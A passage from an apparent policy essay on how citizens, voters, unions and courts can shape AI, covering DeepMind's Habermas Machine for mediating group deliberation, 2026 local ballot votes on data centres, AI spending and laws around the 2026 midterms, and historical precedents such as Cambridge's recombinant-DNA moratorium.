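An assembly of 150 people is a small part of a country, but a discussion among 15,000 would normally be very hard to manage. In a 2024 study, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested one possible solution, an AI system that helps small groups find a statement they can all support. They called it the "Habermas Machine", after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member writes an opinion. The AI drafts several group statements, predicts how each member would rank them and shows the group the most promising ones. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the AI revises it.

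The study involved 5,734 people in Britain and covered questions such as whether to lower the voting age. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. That lead is modest, but an AI can mediate thousands of groups at once. The revised statements also gave weight to minority views. Participants were discussing the questions for a study, so no official had to act on their answers.

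In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Weinberg (2026) argues that AI tools for public deliberation are ready but public institutions are not. Some governments have already used AI in this way. California's Engaged California programme used it to sort residents' views on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires, and Fort Collins, Colorado, used it to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land.

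Weinberg worries that AI summaries make people sound more united than they are. If 200 of 10,000 residents object that a transport plan will hurt one immigrant neighbourhood, the summary may mention only "community impact". The residents can't easily catch the omission, because nobody has time to read all 10,000 comments. Most public bodies don't employ anyone who can check such a system, so they depend on the companies that sell it.

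He recommends returning each summary to the participants so they can correct it before officials see it, much as groups using the Habermas Machine could criticise its drafts. He also wants public bodies to hire technical staff and fund open-source tools. These changes would make large deliberations more trustworthy, but officials could still ignore the results.

### Local votes on data centres

Americans have had a more direct effect by voting on the data centres that AI needs. CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Monterey Park, a Californian city of 60,000, voted 86% to 14% to ban data centres, including at least one that was almost ready to build. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that on 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them.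 The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra public hearing for large industrial projects.

Many of the other results were milder than bans or complete halts, although Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) describes them that way. Urbana and Hubbard in Ohio did approve outright bans, with about three quarters of the vote. Elsewhere, voters capped electricity use (often at 25 megawatts), paused new projects for about 180 days or required public approval for large ones. Citizens, rather than elected officials, initiated more than half of the measures. The campaign group Data Center Resistance estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, so spending evidently did not determine the results.

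Voters sometimes approve data centres. On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, allowed the city to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre already under construction. The developer must repay the bonds. Around 65% of the 1,006 people who voted were in favour (Arkansas Advocate, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*, 2026). Supporters pointed to 200 permanent jobs. Debra Hobbs, who helped force the vote, said the developer's local spending, including a $150,000 donation to schools, had won people over. About 650 votes decided the question, so a vote can be binding even when few people take part.

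It is unclear how much these votes slow AI down. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expect to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. State laws often protect projects that already have permission. The figures probably understate the effect, since they leave out developers who gave up before applying. But those developers can usually find another town, and limits on new data centres may even help owners of existing ones by raising rents.

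Voters were also mostly deciding about issues other than AI. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 Americans in which 65% opposed data centres in their own communities. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, and only 13% mentioned distrust of AI or its makers. A town that refuses a data centre can avoid the noise and the electricity bills, but it does not change how a company tests a model somewhere else.

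WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026) reports that a group representing several data-centre companies responded to the votes soon after the election with a "Good Actor Pledge" to pay for their own power, use less water and be more open with local people. Companies can break this pledge. Voters in the village of Perry, Ohio, went further and approved financial obligations for developers, tied to the jobs and tax revenue the developers promise.

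### AI in the 2026 midterms

AI also became a national election issue. In an NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were not the most important issue for voters, so the results were not a referendum on AI.

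Public First, a political funding network that Dario Amodei and others concerned about AI safety helped fund, spent over $63 million on candidates to support stricter regulation. An opposing network, Leading the Future, spent at least $54 million. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), voters elected 10 of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed and at least 41 of the 48 Leading the Future backed. This doesn't show that voters preferred light regulation, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.

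Public First's winners included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written state AI laws in California and Colorado. Alex Bores, the legislator behind New York's law, lost a Democratic primary in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. The winners will struggle to pass a federal law quickly because 41 senators can block a bill and the president can veto it.

Statewide ballot measures could avoid some of these obstacles, but they are expensive to start. In California, OpenAI and the child-safety group Common Sense Media proposed competing measures on children and chatbots, then merged them in January 2026. The merged measure needed 546,651 signatures to get on the November ballot (Jefferson Public Radio, *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids*, 2026). Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no campaign experience, proposed two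 other measures to create watchdogs for AI companies. He withdrew them in February, blaming threats and intimidation, mainly from OpenAI, which had asked the state to investigate his connections (SFist, *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI*, 2026).

In September California's governor signed "Adam's Law", named after a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT. It requires chatbot companies to check users' ages and offer help in a crisis, and makes them liable if they fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. *After ‘tense negotiations’ with OpenAI, California enacts law named for teen* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all took part in the negotiations. The possibility of a ballot measure may have made companies more willing to compromise, but lawmakers had been working on such rules before anyone proposed one.

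### Unions and courts

Workers can sometimes use union contracts to bind companies on technology without waiting for a law. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. Their new contract bars studios from crediting AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it, and requires studios to tell writers when material they are given is AI-generated. American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts won limits on automation in a contract they approved in February 2025, after a three-day strike.

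Both groups had leverage because employers could not quickly replace them, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could take that leverage away. A contract also covers only its own industry and eventually expires. It can protect screenwriters from a studio's use of AI, but it gives them no say over how an AI company trains its models.

Lawsuits can affect AI companies more directly. In 2025 a group of authors won a $1.5 billion settlement from Anthropic for copying pirated books. But the judge had already ruled that training AI on lawfully bought books was legal, so Anthropic paid for how it had obtained the books and could still train on books it bought. Courts mostly act after someone has been harmed, which would be too late to prevent an irreversible disaster.

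Courts can protect a community's right to set its own rules. In the 1980s, a consulting company that was studying certain toxic chemicals for the Defense Department sued Cambridge, Massachusetts, over the city's ban on storing them. The state's highest court upheld the ban and ruled that federal law did not prevent cities from setting stricter health rules. The outcome could be different for state AI laws if Congress passed a law overriding them.

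### What gives participants influence?

Supporters of participation often claim that ordinary people reach sensible, moderate conclusions when they have time and good information. Most of the deliberative cases fit this claim. The Cambridge board allowed research with added precautions, and Meta's participants accepted human-like chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to a chatbot. GM Nation's feedback forms were much more one-sided, but the people who sent them may not have discussed the subject with anyone who disagreed.

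Some of this moderation may come from how the question was framed. Meta asked how chatbots should behave, which gave participants little opportunity to say that the company should not build them. The scientists at Asilomar limited their own discussion in a similar way. Moderate answers to a narrow question are weak evidence that people would accept the technology if they could also reject it. The Cambridge case is stronger evidence, because the council could have banned the research and its mayor wanted to.

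The cases partly support a second common claim, that participants have influence only if those in power promise in advance to follow their advice. The French president publicly made citizens such a promise, but still rejected or weakened much of what they proposed. Cambridge's council adopted all of the participants' recommendations without having promised to. It had the legal power to act, and it had to make some decision because the moratorium was about to run out. Voters in Monterey Park didn't need a promise because state law made their vote binding.

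Participants seem to have most influence when someone with the power to act must decide soon and ignoring them would be damaging or illegal. A promise can help by making it embarrassing to ignore them, but this was not enough in France. The AI companies' exercises involved no legal duty or deadline, which is probably why they changed so little. These are only a handful of cases, though, and people are more likely to write about the successful ones.

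### Has participation ever kept up with a technology this fast?

Cambridge went from its first moratorium to a law in seven months, and the French convention took 22 months from its first meeting to the climate law. At AI's recent pace, the length of tasks it can do would more than triple in seven months and grow about 45-fold in 22. Taiwan took four months, in which task length would only double, but its assembly was dealing with fraudulent adverts, which are much easier to regulate than the development of more capable models.

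Cambridge could take seven months because the council stopped the disputed experiments first. Research inside the city therefore did not get far ahead of the board, but research elsewhere could. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard scientist who helped found Biogen, feared delays in Cambridge and did important gene-cloning experiments at a British biological weapons laboratory instead. A city that paused AI training on its own would have the same problem, and AI researchers can move their work to another data centre more easily than biologists can move a laboratory.

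No case shows the public steering a technology that was improving as fast as AI. The closest precedents suggest that people might do this by writing rules in advance, as they might for emergency powers, or by having a government pause the risky work while they decide. Voters are already using the second method for data centres. Hollis, Maine, for example, scheduled a vote for 8 December on whether to pause new ones for 180 days. No government has yet paused the training of powerful AI models so that a citizens' panel could decide how it should continue.
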